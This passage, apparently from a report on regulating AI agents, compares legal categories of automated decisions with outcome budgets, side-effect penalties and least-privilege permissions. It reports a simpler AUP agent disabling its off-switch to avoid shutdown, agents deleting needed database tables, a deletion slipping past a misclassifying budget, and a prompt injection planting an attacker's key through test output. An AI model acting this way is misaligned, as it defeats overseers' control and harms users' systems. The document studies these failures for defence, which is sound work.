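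Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to *Colorado Hits Reset* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), the new law drops the required impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination by algorithms. Companies must instead notify people and explain any unfavourable result.

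Colorado's replacement AI law applies to technology that "materially influences" a "consequential decision". Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists seven areas these decisions cover: jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care, loans and other financial services, and essential government services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

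| Law | Which decisions | How large the machine's part must be |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | those with legal or similarly significant effects | it decides alone, or others draw strongly on its output |
| UK | those with legal or similarly significant effects | no meaningful human involvement |
| California | five listed areas | it replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |
| Colorado | seven listed areas | it materially influences the result |

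The UK and California use the same phrase for different classes, much as two of the technical lists use "R2" for different levels of risk. An automated refusal of car insurance is a consequential decision in Colorado but falls outside California's list. In the UK, its classification depends on how badly it affects the person. Lists of areas are easier to apply than tests based on effects, but they include some trivial decisions that those tests exclude and leave out some serious ones that those tests include.

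The laws also differ on what a human reviewer changes. In the UK and California, a company can take a decision out of the class by involving a person properly. Colorado's law covers even a person's decision if the technology influenced it enough. People readily approve an agent's requests, so "meaningful" involvement may be hard to establish from a record that shows only who clicked "approve".

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

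The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts whole systems by what they are for, with separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Its most demanding duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

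Annex III covers a system if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its documents and marketing. The provider classifies the system before anyone uses it, and a national authority can later check the classification and impose penalties.

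Providers of Annex III systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason is that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its staff keep up to date, standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

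A provider can exempt a listed system that has only a minor part in the decision. The Act's current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, allows this on four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
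- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour.

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission released its interpretation of these rules, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

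The distinctions in the draft can be narrow. A system that files visa documents into folders such as "travel itinerary" may be exempt, but not if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that is a judgement about the case. A system that gives an official the relevant legal provisions may be doing preparatory work, but not if it recommends an outcome for the particular applicant. The provider doesn't have to show separately that the system is low-risk, because meeting one of the four conditions is enough.

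Human involvement matters less here than in the laws on automated decisions. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the class. A reviewer affects classification only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

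The draft also prevents providers from escaping the rules by splitting a system into parts. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, and a part that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. The draft explicitly applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### Systems for every purpose

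Classifying by intended purpose works well for a product such as exam-marking software, which its maker sells for one job. But the maker of a general assistant might describe it only as a tool for helping with any kind of work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that it was unsettled whether authorities had to accept the provider's description or could consider how people really used the system. If the description were decisive, a provider could avoid the high-risk class by keeping it vague.

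Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines is meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as useful across a broad range of contexts and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The system is then high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

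A provider that doesn't mention recruitment is therefore treated as including it. The rule is easy to apply, but the "high-risk" class could then cover almost any general assistant whose provider hasn't excluded every listed use. The class applies to the whole system, so the same product would be high-risk whether it was screening job applicants or summarising a meeting.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice this leaves for companies that build general-purpose agent platforms. They can restrict the platform's purpose by contract and by technical means, or design it to meet the strictest requirements they can foresee applying to it. A contract can exclude recruitment in one sentence, but a technical restriction requires software that detects when a user is recruiting, which is again a classification problem. What counts as recruitment is also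 unclear at the edges. The Commission includes choosing a freelancer, but not evaluating bids for a contract, unless that in practice means choosing the person who made the bid.

Paragraph 12 may also be challenged in court. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside a system's intended purpose. A provider could object that the Commission is using foreseeability to bring in uses the provider never intended. The Commission could answer that a provider who advertises a tool for everything has invited those uses, so they aren't misuse.

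In one part of the Act, lawmakers have gone beyond stated purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that postponed the dates, also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to systems meant for this. It also applies to any system for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. A general image generator can therefore break the rule whatever purpose its documents state.

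### Ranking job applicants

Suppose a company gives its staff a general assistant that can read files, search email and write documents. A manager has 80 applications for one job in a folder and asks the assistant for the best ten, in order. The assistant reads the 80 files and writes a one-page list.

In the financial classes that Hsu and colleagues propose, this counts as reading, analysing and recommending (A1, A2 and A4), all near the bottom of the table. Nothing leaves the company, and the manager can discard the list. Under Annex III, it is clearly a high-risk use, because the other 70 people may lose their chance of the job. The same act therefore ranks very differently in a list based on tools and a list based on uses.

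Once the postponed rules apply, the first step under the AI Act is to find the use in Annex III, which includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The second is to check whether the assistant's intended purpose includes that use. If the provider sells the assistant for any office task and hasn't consistently excluded recruitment, then under paragraph 12 recruitment counts as part of its intended purpose. Ranking people by their suitability is profiling, so no exemption is available, even though the manager has the final say.

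Now suppose the provider has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials. The assistant isn't high-risk on account of recruitment when the company buys it. But under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the company used the assistant for recruitment, it would be responsible for the compliance of a system it didn't build. The original provider must normally help, for example by supplying documentation and describing known failures. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

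It isn't obvious that a single request changes a system's intended purpose. A company policy of using the assistant for every vacancy would make a stronger case that the purpose had changed. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle what counts as a change.

The manager might also want help with the rest of the hiring process. The draft guidelines give examples of systems built for many of these tasks:

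| Task | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge each application by email | exempt |
| Arrange interview times | exempt |
| Put details from CVs into a searchable database | exempt |
| Check a lawyer's registration with the bar association | exempt |
| Write a job description from requirements that a recruiter has set | exempt |
| Work out the required skills and qualifications as well | high-risk |
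| Score applicants' answers and rank them for interview | high-risk |
| Rank vacancies for a job-seeker | not on the list |

The last two rows both involve matching people to jobs, and the systems may use the same CVs and job descriptions. The European Commission leaves out the job-seeker's tool because the candidate controls it and the employer never receives the result. The rows about job descriptions differ only in who chooses the requirements. A general assistant could do every task in the table in one session, and the exempt tasks would lose their exemption if they were part of a system that influences who gets the job.

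Even the Commission sometimes labels tasks inconsistently. It describes the CV database as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Either ground is enough for an exemption, but the mismatch suggests that the two categories are hard to keep apart.

Under the laws on automated decisions, the result depends more on what the manager does next. If she invites the ten and never opens the other 70 applications, the company has probably made an automated decision about those 70 people under the GDPR and the UK law. The same is probably true in California if its regulations cover the company, since she has considered nothing besides the assistant's output. If she reads all 80 applications carefully and treats the list as a second opinion, these three laws probably don't apply to the ranking. Colorado's law still might, because it covers outputs that materially influence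 a decision, and Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists rankings as an example.

The assistant makes the same tool calls in either case. Whether its ranking counts as an automated decision depends on how carefully the manager later reads the applications, and neither the assistant nor a monitor can check that when the assistant writes the list.

### Can the categories keep up with agents?

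Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies on assumptions that agents undermine, including that people can draw a clear boundary around a system when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. A model's developer can't foresee risks that arise only when somebody connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. Their main concern falls under test 4 (persistence), because the provider classifies the system before most of the relevant facts exist.

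Nannini and colleagues are less critical of the categories. They think lawmakers deliberately left out a legal class called "agent" so that the definitions would survive changes in technology. They also accept that the law should regulate the same design heavily when it screens CVs and lightly when it summarises meetings, because different people are at risk. They object that an agent's behaviour may drift after release, and conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace that drift.

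Their work also shows how unsettled the classification of assistants has been. In April 2026 they listed typical kinds of agent with the laws that apply to each. Their entry for personal assistants included transparency and privacy duties but no high-risk classification. Six weeks later, the Commission published paragraph 12, under which an assistant marketed for everything is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses. The two readings are compatible if the provider limits the assistant to email, calendars and travel, but many providers of general assistants advertise much more than that.

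A defender of the Act could reply that every legal category has unclear edges and that the law has ways of dealing with them. Hart didn't think lawmakers should try to settle every question in advance, because their rules would then bind people in situations lawmakers didn't yet understand. Courts can settle some questions later, as the court did in the SCHUFA judgment when it gave the very vague word "decision" a workable meaning by asking what the law was meant to protect.

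The Commission takes the same approach in its draft. In staff management, it interprets "decision" to include a failure to act, such as not promoting someone, and a manager's formal decision that relies significantly on a system's output. It excludes everyday matters such as who gets which office space. An employer can apply this interpretation to many unlisted situations.

The list of uses in Annex III can also change, because the Commission reviews it every year and can add, modify or remove uses without a new Act of the Parliament and Council. Before adding a use, it must consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it and how reversible the result is. Several of the technical lists use the same factors. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. If agents cause serious harm outside those areas, such as in managing people's personal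 finances beyond credit and insurance, lawmakers have to amend the Act to cover it.

These repairs are also slow. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the SCHUFA judgment came five and a half years later. The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but even the draft was more than three months late. The duties for Annex III systems will apply more than six years after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. In Colorado, legislators abandoned one set of categories before anyone had used it.

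Delay does less damage in law than it would in a permission system. A court can take years over one borderline case because it decides afterwards, with evidence and argument from both sides, and can often order compensation for harm, whereas an agent's reviewer has seconds to decide. Open-textured words can work tolerably well for deciding which companies must document their systems or notify applicants, but they are much harder to use as instructions to software that has to allow or block the next tool call.

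To connect the two, Nannini and colleagues propose arranging an agent's work in four levels: the domain (such as recruitment), the business process, the type of decision, and the single action. Each action would inherit its legal duties and risk profile from the levels above, with exceptions where needed. Software would then combine these with facts available at the time, such as the model's confidence and who is affected, to choose the form of human oversight. The same type of action could therefore get different oversight at different times.

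## Would limits on outcomes work better than lists of decisions?

The four-level scheme from Nannini and colleagues still requires somebody to classify each action before it runs. A limit on outcomes lets the agent choose the means. In the earlier deletion example, an agent had three ways to destroy a quarter's sales figures, and whoever writes a list of decisions has to anticipate all of them. The limit "The sales figures must still be recoverable tomorrow" covers all three, along with any method nobody has thought of, and the agent can still delete scratch files without asking.

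The case for limits on outcomes follows from the failures on test 3 (uniform treatment). If the same decision is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, a rule about the harm should lead to fewer mistakes than a rule about the decision. Researchers and companies have tried hard budgets, penalties for an agent's side effects, and liability for whatever damage occurs.

### Penalties for side effects

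In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A designer can easily reward a robot for crossing a room but can't list everything it might knock over on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for disturbing the environment:

*total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)*

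Here *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *s′* is a baseline for comparison, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Walking around a vase loses a robot little reward, so the penalty is enough to stop it from breaking the vase. A robot that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it gets no reward otherwise.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to every possible state *x*:

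*d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)*

*N* is the number of states, and *R(s, x)* measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact. Breaking a hundred vases makes far more states unreachable. Measures based only on whether the agent can return to its starting point give the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

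The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that people cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt, which stopped a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken in that world.

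*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designers intended.

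*penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

*AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)*

*R(s, a)* is now the task reward. *Qᵢ(s, a)* is how well the agent could still do at goal *i* after action *a*, and *∅* means doing nothing. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with values of 10, 8 and 2 if the agent does nothing. Walking through the vase changes them to 9, 2 and 2, for a penalty of 7. Walking around it changes them to 9, 8 and 2, for a penalty of 1. With *λ* at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the short route through the vase has a task reward of 1 and a total of about 0.77. The long route around it has a task reward of 0.9 and a total of about 0.87. The agent therefore walks around the vase without having been told that vases matter.

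Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The full version behaved well in all of them, and as few as five random goals could be enough. A simpler version disabled its own off-switch to avoid a shutdown due two steps later. With the experiments' settings, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 if the comparison covers only the next step, but 250 if it includes the eventual shutdown. Looking further ahead fixes the problem but requires a model of what will happen. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, compared with doing nothing. They also say that computing their measure exactly is impractical beyond grid worlds.

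Later researchers have relaxed some of these limits. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used AUP with a single random goal in larger simulations. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extended AUP to agents that can't observe everything. He ranked it fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task.

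Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models. They replace the *Q* values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust the weight of the penalty after every action:

*λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)*

*ℓₜ* is the harm from the last action, *α* is the rate of harm the deployer will accept, and *η* is the step size. With *η* at 0.1 and *α* at 0.05, a violation that counts as 1 raises *λ* by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean steps to offset one violation. In a text adventure game, an unconstrained model had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent. A target of 15 per cent reduced the rate to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward, and a target of 5 per cent reduced it to 6.2 per cent but lowered the reward by about a quarter. The method controls an average and responds to harm that has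 already happened, and Overman and Bayati accept that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

A penalty can also discourage useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents that could do each other favours that could harm an absent team. Penalising that harm cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

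### Budgets

A budget caps the total effect an agent may have. Twenty payments of 500 euros could each pass a per-payment limit, but together they would exceed a cap of 5,000 euros a day. Software can enforce the cap by keeping a running total, without knowing what the money is for. A deployer can also cap the number of customer records that leave the company, or the number of files an agent changes without a backup. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) recommends also keeping a limit on the number of steps, because an agent that tries one new call after another may do more damage than one that gets stuck.

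The weakness of a budget is that it limits how much the agent does, regardless of why. The unwanted $12 travel insurance in Yan's experiment would fit within almost any spending cap, as would most harmless oversteps. Effects other than spending also lack a natural unit. One leaked password can do more damage than 10,000 leaked postcodes, so a data budget needs weights, and somebody has to sort the data to assign them. For irreversible changes, the right budget is often zero, which amounts to banning them as a class. Waghmare and Sufi suggest pre-approved budgets for actions that the user can compensate for at a known cost, but would never let an agent take an irreversible action on its own.

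### Pricing an agent's authority

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) converts different kinds of effect into one unit by pricing each action as an insurer would. Before an action runs, software estimates how much more the action could lose than a fixed safe alternative, and adds a margin for error. If this sum, the reserve, fits within the remaining budget, the software sets it aside and issues a token for that exact action. The token becomes invalid if the relevant data change before the action runs. If the reserve doesn't fit, the software carries out the safe alternative or passes the decision to a person.

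Chen proves that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, cumulative losses stay within cumulative reserves throughout, provided that the chance of a loss exceeding its reserve is at most *αₛ* at each step *s* and these chances add up to no more than *α*. For 100 steps with a 0.05 per cent chance each, that probability is at least 95 per cent. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates used to set each reserve.

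The safe alternative depends on which of seven classes the action belongs to:

| Class | Example | If the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | view an order | runs anyway, at no charge |
| Additive write | save an internal note | runs anyway, at no charge |
| Modifying write | update an address | record the change without making it |
| Destructive | delete a database table | log the proposal |
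| Monetary, low | issue a small coupon | runs anyway, at no charge |
| Monetary, high | issue a large refund | draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | email a customer | pass it to a person |

Chen tested the scheme on database work, simulated refunds, and recorded retail and airline conversations. The budget needed to let the agent use half of its authority, weighted by class and size, ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for databases. The refund simulation shows that a budget can add to a list by reducing losses. At 400 units, the agent could use 63 per cent of its authority, and average losses were $52, compared with $302 without limits.

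The database results are less encouraging. The agents never carried out a destructive action with a budget of 6,250 units, but they did so in 53.3 per cent of runs with 6,500, and average losses rose from $227 to $947. Deleting a table uses about 6,400 units, so the budget either blocked or allowed that whole class of action, whether or not anybody still needed the table.

In a live test with three models and two tasks, a budget of 500 units prevented all losses in 30 runs. But that budget was too small to allow either harmful action, so a ban on both would have worked equally well. With a budget of 6,500 units, two of the models deleted a still-needed table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five.

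Chen's stress tests show how much the required reserve depends on how an action is classed. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons, each in the low monetary class, needed none. Chen fixed this by adding up related payments and setting the reserve at 1.5 × (total − 50), which gives 675 in both cases. In another test, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general database tool. The software classed the command as an external commitment, required a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run. Parsing the command before setting the reserve fixed this, but so far only for the patterns in the test.

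Insurance pricing therefore reintroduces a list of classes, and a misclassified action gets the wrong price. Chen defines the classes by effects, such as whether money moves or an outsider is affected, which makes them harder to evade by renaming a tool. But the software reads those effects from each tool's specification. It would treat a code merge that triggers a public release as an internal change unless somebody had recorded the release in the specification.

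### Paying for harm afterwards

If a company has to pay for any damage its agent causes, nobody needs to list the forbidden actions in advance, and the company has a reason to look for cheap precautions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. The airline had to honour the policy, and no specific rule against inventing one was needed.

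Insurance spreads the cost, and insurers can charge careful companies less. When electrical appliances were new, property insurers founded a laboratory to test them, and its safety mark became an informal condition of cover. Trout and colleagues think that cover for agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers pool their data and agree on standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and his report also gives reasons for doubt:

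- As of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in older policies that don't mention AI, so nobody had priced it. Insurers have begun to write exclusions, which leaves their customers uncovered.
- Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so the records are soon out of date.
- Three companies supply the models for over 80 per cent of deployments. A fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

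To address the second problem, Trout and colleagues propose basing prices on regular performance tests, while *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from logs of what each agent does. The third problem may be too large for private insurers, and Trout and colleagues expect governments to cover the worst catastrophes. Payment is also a limited safeguard because it compensates for lost sales much better than for a published medical record or a death.

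### Catching the effect in time

Software has to predict a harmful effect from the tool call in order to block it. Enforcing a limit on outcomes therefore means classifying actions by their expected effects, which has the same difficulties that auto mode's classifier had when it lacked facts about the user's systems.

Simulation helps where developers can copy the relevant part of the world. Wu and colleagues' restorable containers prevented most of the damage in their tests because a file system is easy to copy. Developers can also replace real tools with a language model that imitates them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that this brings out risky actions in testing without real consequences. But developers can't be certain from a simulated email how the real customer will react.

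Staged commitment reduces the need for prediction by preparing a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps for an action and shows them to the user before they approve it. It also describes a system that plans a compensating action for each step of a task and, if the task fails, runs them in reverse order. An undo period is simpler. If the mail server holds every message for ten minutes, the user has that long to stop a bad one after the agent sends it.

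All of this works best where the software controls everything that changed. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), agents that could roll back their moves had over 99 per cent fewer catastrophic failures in two small test environments. For agents in the real world, *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which software can only partly roll back. *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy before any destructive change but can't recall a sent email, so it recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, which is itself a list with one class. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that few systems could reverse actions an agent had taken because of a bad record in its memory, and that fewer still could undo a payment or a deletion.

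Even on one computer, whether an action can be undone depends on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Drafts in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three. They also tried to reverse an agent's edit to a file that somebody else had since changed. If the two changes were in separate paragraphs, merging the versions kept the later work. If both changes were on the same line, the software left the file as it was.

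Sorting by reversibility may not reduce approval prompts either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs and found that their software would have paused for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on reading and writing. But their software stopped the harmful step in all 29 attacks that they could trace, while the simple rule stopped it in 18. All of that gain came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

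Delays can also mislead the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites an experiment in which leading agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 per cent of cases where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. An agent that checks for a payment before it clears may pay again, and a budget that counts only cleared payments would not stop the second payment. Chen's scheme avoids that budgeting mistake by setting the reserve aside before the action runs.

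### One effect, several agents

Side-effect penalties compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and attribute the difference to the agent. Suppose two agents each send the same confidential file to the same outsider within a minute. If either had held back, the outsider would still have received the file, so this comparison attributes the leak to neither agent, and neither is penalized for it.

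A shared budget handles some of these cases. In Chen's scheme, several agents can draw on one account, and the software prevents them from spending the same reserve twice. This works inside one company, but when several companies are involved, people have to reconstruct who caused what. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer can't enforce an exclusion for faults in somebody else's model unless it can tell from the logs where the fault arose. They also describe failures that emerge when many agents interact, in which there may be no single bad decision.

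### Which effects count?

Somebody also has to choose which effects to limit. The game in Overman and Bayati's test came with 13 categories of ethical violation, and an insurance contract has to define what it covers and excludes. AUP seems to avoid the choice by using random goals, but these don't reflect what people care about. By such a measure, an agent that archives 500 old emails may change more of the world than one that sends a single password to a stranger. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback.

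The best argument for limiting outcomes is that a list of effects can be much shorter than a list of actions and should last longer. New tools keep adding ways to lose data, but "data that nobody can recover" remains one category. Chen used the same seven classes for databases, refunds, shopping and flights, although the database work never involved the monetary classes.

Each category in a shorter list takes more judgement to apply. Yan's labellers agreed closely on what a tool does, but Sufi's ratings of the reversibility of a tool's effects matched the original labels only about half the time. Spending is the main exception because the amount is usually an argument of the tool call, so software can enforce a cap without anyone judging what the payment will lead to.

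## Would limits on capabilities work better than lists of decisions?

A spending cap still lets an agent pay the wrong person if the amount is within the cap. If the agent has no way to pay, its owner needs neither a cap nor a rule about payments, and nobody has to work out whether the user would have wanted a particular payment.

A company can withdraw one agent's access in a minute. Limits on the abilities of the agent's model, however, are mostly up to the model's developer, and they apply to everyone who uses the model.

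### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that every program should have only the access its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, along with the requirement that the system check every access. Ordinary computers follow the principle loosely. A program can usually open any file its user can open, just by naming it. Security researchers call this ambient authority, and many agents inherit it from whoever runs them.

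The alternative is the kind of capability that Hardy wanted for the compiler. A program can't forge or strengthen one, but it can pass on a weaker version, such as one that permits reading but not writing.

Companies mostly approximate this with sandboxes and scoped credentials. A scoped credential is a key that works only for certain operations, such as reading one repository for the next hour. Software outside the model enforces both, so planted text that misleads the model doesn't give the agent more access.

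### Different access for each sub-agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies least privilege to coding agents that divide their work among sub-agents. In its example, a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent has one sub-agent, the runner, run the tests and another, the patcher, edit the code. An attacker has planted a message in the tests' output saying that a security key has changed and giving a new value to write into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. A list of dangerous actions wouldn't catch this edit, because the repair itself requires writing to source files.

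Their system, CapScope, fixes the agents' access before any of them reads the project. A separate model call receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and it predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software turns this prediction into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it. Each permission has a type (read, write or execute) and a scope, such as one folder or one command. When the main agent delegates a job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and the software grants only those that fit under the ceiling:

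*granted = {r ∈ requested : r ⪯ c for some c ∈ ceiling}*

Here *r ⪯ c* means that *r* has the same type as *c* and a scope that is no wider. If the ceiling permits writing anywhere in `src`, the patcher can get permission to write to `src/parser.py`, but no sub-agent can get permission to write outside `src`. The runner gets permission to read files and run tests, but not to write. If it tries to change the key, the software blocks the change.

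The researchers tested four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with instructions planted in places such as the documentation, code comments and test output.

| Arrangement | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One set of permissions for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
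| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list covered familiar hazards, such as opening password files and deleting whole folders. It made almost no difference because the planted text asked for ordinary actions that a different task might well need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Permissions chosen for the task helped more, but all the sub-agents shared them, so the runner could write wherever the patcher could.

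CapScope doesn't need the model to recognise an attack. In 34 of its 75 runs, the model tried to do what the planted text asked, and the software nearly always stopped it. The three successful attacks all came through a file of instructions that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still get through when the permissions granted are broader than the job needs, or when planted text influences which permissions the main agent requests.

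The limits modestly reduced the number of completed repairs but added a lot of time, partly because blocked agents kept repeating the same attempt. CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner found the right fix but had no permission to apply it, and it never reached the patcher. The other three had working code but ran out of time. The limits would probably hinder larger jobs more, since it is harder to predict at the start which files they will need.

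### Fifteen permissions for an office

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a scheme for office agents with 15 permissions, such as `confluence_read` (internal documents), `database_read`, `email_send_external` and `code_execute`. Most correspond to a credential that a company could issue or withhold. An agent receives a permission for a task only if it passes three checks:

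1. The employee's department is allowed to hold it. The legal team's agents, for example, never get direct access to the database.
2. A model separate from the agent predicts from the user's request that the task needs it. An engineer's agent that has to summarise an internal page gets `confluence_read` and nothing else.
3. It doesn't complete a forbidden combination. An agent that can read the database can't also email outsiders or make web requests.

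The third check prevents some harmful sequences without tracking the order of steps. An agent can't read the database and then email an outsider if it never holds both permissions during a task.

Noyan has not yet trained the model for the second check or tested the three checks together. The paper's evidence comes from 600 invented requests to a fictional company with six departments. One model call wrote the requests and another labelled the permissions each one needed. A human reviewer labelled 60 of the requests separately and chose exactly the same permissions as the model for 68.3 per cent of them (kappa 0.917). The reviewer then rechecked the disagreements and attributed half of them to human error, which raised the exact matches to 85.0 per cent and kappa to 0.967. These later figures are weaker evidence because the reviewer was settling disagreements over their own labels.

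Even by the later figures, about one request in seven had at least one wrong permission. Most errors were omissions, and the model left out 4.4 per cent of the permissions the tasks needed. The reviewer and the model agreed much less often about how sensitive a task's data were, giving the same rating of low, medium or high in 60 per cent of cases.

The departments' ceilings also needed changes. In the first set of requests, Noyan found 46 cases where a plausible task needed a permission that the department couldn't hold. Engineers, for instance, receive email from outside the company, but their agents had no permission to read it. After Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the company's policy and generated new requests, only three such cases remained. Part of that drop may have occurred because the model was given the clarified policy when it wrote the new requests.

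One repair shows how permissions can conflict. Noyan let the data team's agents make web requests so that they could add live outside figures to reports. But the third check prevents an agent from holding both that permission and database access, so no agent can combine outside figures with the company's own data in one task. Noyan acknowledges that such rules will disrupt legitimate work unless they distinguish between destinations, such as an internal server and a public website.

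### When one permission includes the others

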